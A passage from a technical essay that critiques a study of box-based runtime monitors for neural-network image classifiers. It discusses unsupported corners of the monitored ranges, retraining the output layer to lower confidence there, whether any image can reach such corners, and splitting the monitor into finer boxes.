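We should expect high confidence at a corner, whether or not training data are nearby. Each digit's score is a weighted sum of the monitored values, and a weighted sum over a box reaches its highest and lowest values at corners. Gaps between the scores therefore tend to be large there, and softmax turns large gaps into high confidence. A comparison with points from the middle of the box, or with supported corners if there were any, would have shown whether the lack of training data makes a difference. The experiment still shows that a range monitor can accept neuron values at which the network is confident for no good reason.

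### Retraining the last layers

The proposed repair trains the network to give low-confidence outputs at these corners. Cheng and colleagues freeze every layer up to and including the monitored one, because changing them would invalidate the recorded ranges. They then retrain the remaining layers on neuron values from the training images, with their usual labels, and on values drawn from the corners, with a target of 1/10 for each digit.

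After retraining, the reported average softmax value for all the corner points was 1/10. Accuracy went from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images. These changes correspond to about 60 more errors among 60,000 training images and slightly fewer errors among 10,000 test images, so the repair barely changed accuracy.

Only the output layer follows the monitored layer, so the retrained part can only compute a weighted sum of the monitored layer's outputs for each digit. If the ten sums are nearly equal at corners spread over the whole box, they must be nearly equal everywhere in the box, including at the points produced by images of real digits. So unless the retrained part had an extra layer, either the 1,000 corners came from a small part of the box, or the network also became much less confident about ordinary digits. The paper reports accuracy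 on ordinary digits after retraining, but not confidence.

The corners could easily have come from a small part of the box. A program that reads corners off a BDD path by path gets many that share their first bits, and varying just ten neurons produces 1,024 corners. If the program instead chooses each branch with a probability proportional to the number of corners below it, every corner is equally likely to be picked.

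Cheng and colleagues say that the retrained network can recognise unfamiliar inputs near the unsupported corners, because its confidence there is close to 1/10. They seem to have measured this on the same corners they used for retraining. A proper test would use other corners, and would also check whether any unfamiliar images end up near a corner.

### Does any image lead to such a corner?

Some corners are impossible to reach. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 3 and two neurons, $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, x-1)$. In training, $a$ ranges from 0 to 3 and $b$ from 0 to 2, so the box has a corner where $a$ is near 0 and $b$ is near 2. But $b$ is near 2 only if $x$ is near 3, and then $a$ is near 3 too. No input can produce this corner, so more training data could not support it. Preferring distant corners may favour impossible ones, because training data can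 never come close to them.

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making images for their corners. In the first, they hoped that each neuron would respond to a particular part of the image, so that a person could assemble a new image from the parts that drive each neuron to the required high or low value. For each neuron, they took the five images with the highest values and the five with the lowest, and traced the values back to the pixels. The parts were not distinct enough to do this. On a 20 km/h sign, for example, the area behind a neuron's highest values largely overlapped with the area behind its lowest.

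The other attempt started from a training image $x$ with label $y$ and changed its pixels step by step to reduce

$$-\lambda \cdot \text{crossentropy}(f(x), y) + \lVert f^{(l)}(x) - p_c \rVert_2.$$

The left term gets smaller as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. The right term is the distance between the image's neuron values and a point $p_c$ in the chosen corner, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In one example, an altered "1" landed in the corner and the network classified it as a "4". So an image can reach at least one corner, although a camera may never capture an image like this one, which a program tuned to land there. With a small δ, the method often had difficulty reaching the corner, and the paper doesn't give a success rate.

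A failed search doesn't prove that a corner is unreachable. Cheng and colleagues point out that only formal verification could settle that. But a verification program that allows every combination of pixels might return an image of pure noise, and someone would still have to judge whether the car or the scanner could record it. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) starts from the input instead, creating unusual images. This avoids the question of whether the input exists, but the images need not fall into the gaps of a particular monitor.

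### Closing the gaps instead

An engineer who finds empty corners can also change the monitor to stop accepting them. For future work, Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing the box with several smaller ones. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* supports this idea. On every benchmark it covers, boxes around correctly classified images overlapped with boxes around misclassified ones until the researchers split the data into finer clusters. The paper also warns that a monitor built from too little data is unreliable, which limits how finely the data can be split.

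Another solution is to use the search's enlarged set $T^{\leq\Delta}$ as a monitor. It is a stored set of the 2018 kind, with several bits per neuron and Δ as the tolerance. Looking up each input's code in this set would flag every corner that the search returns. It would probably also flag many ordinary images, because each extra interval gives a new image more ways to differ from the recorded ones. The 2022 paper doesn't test this monitor, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.
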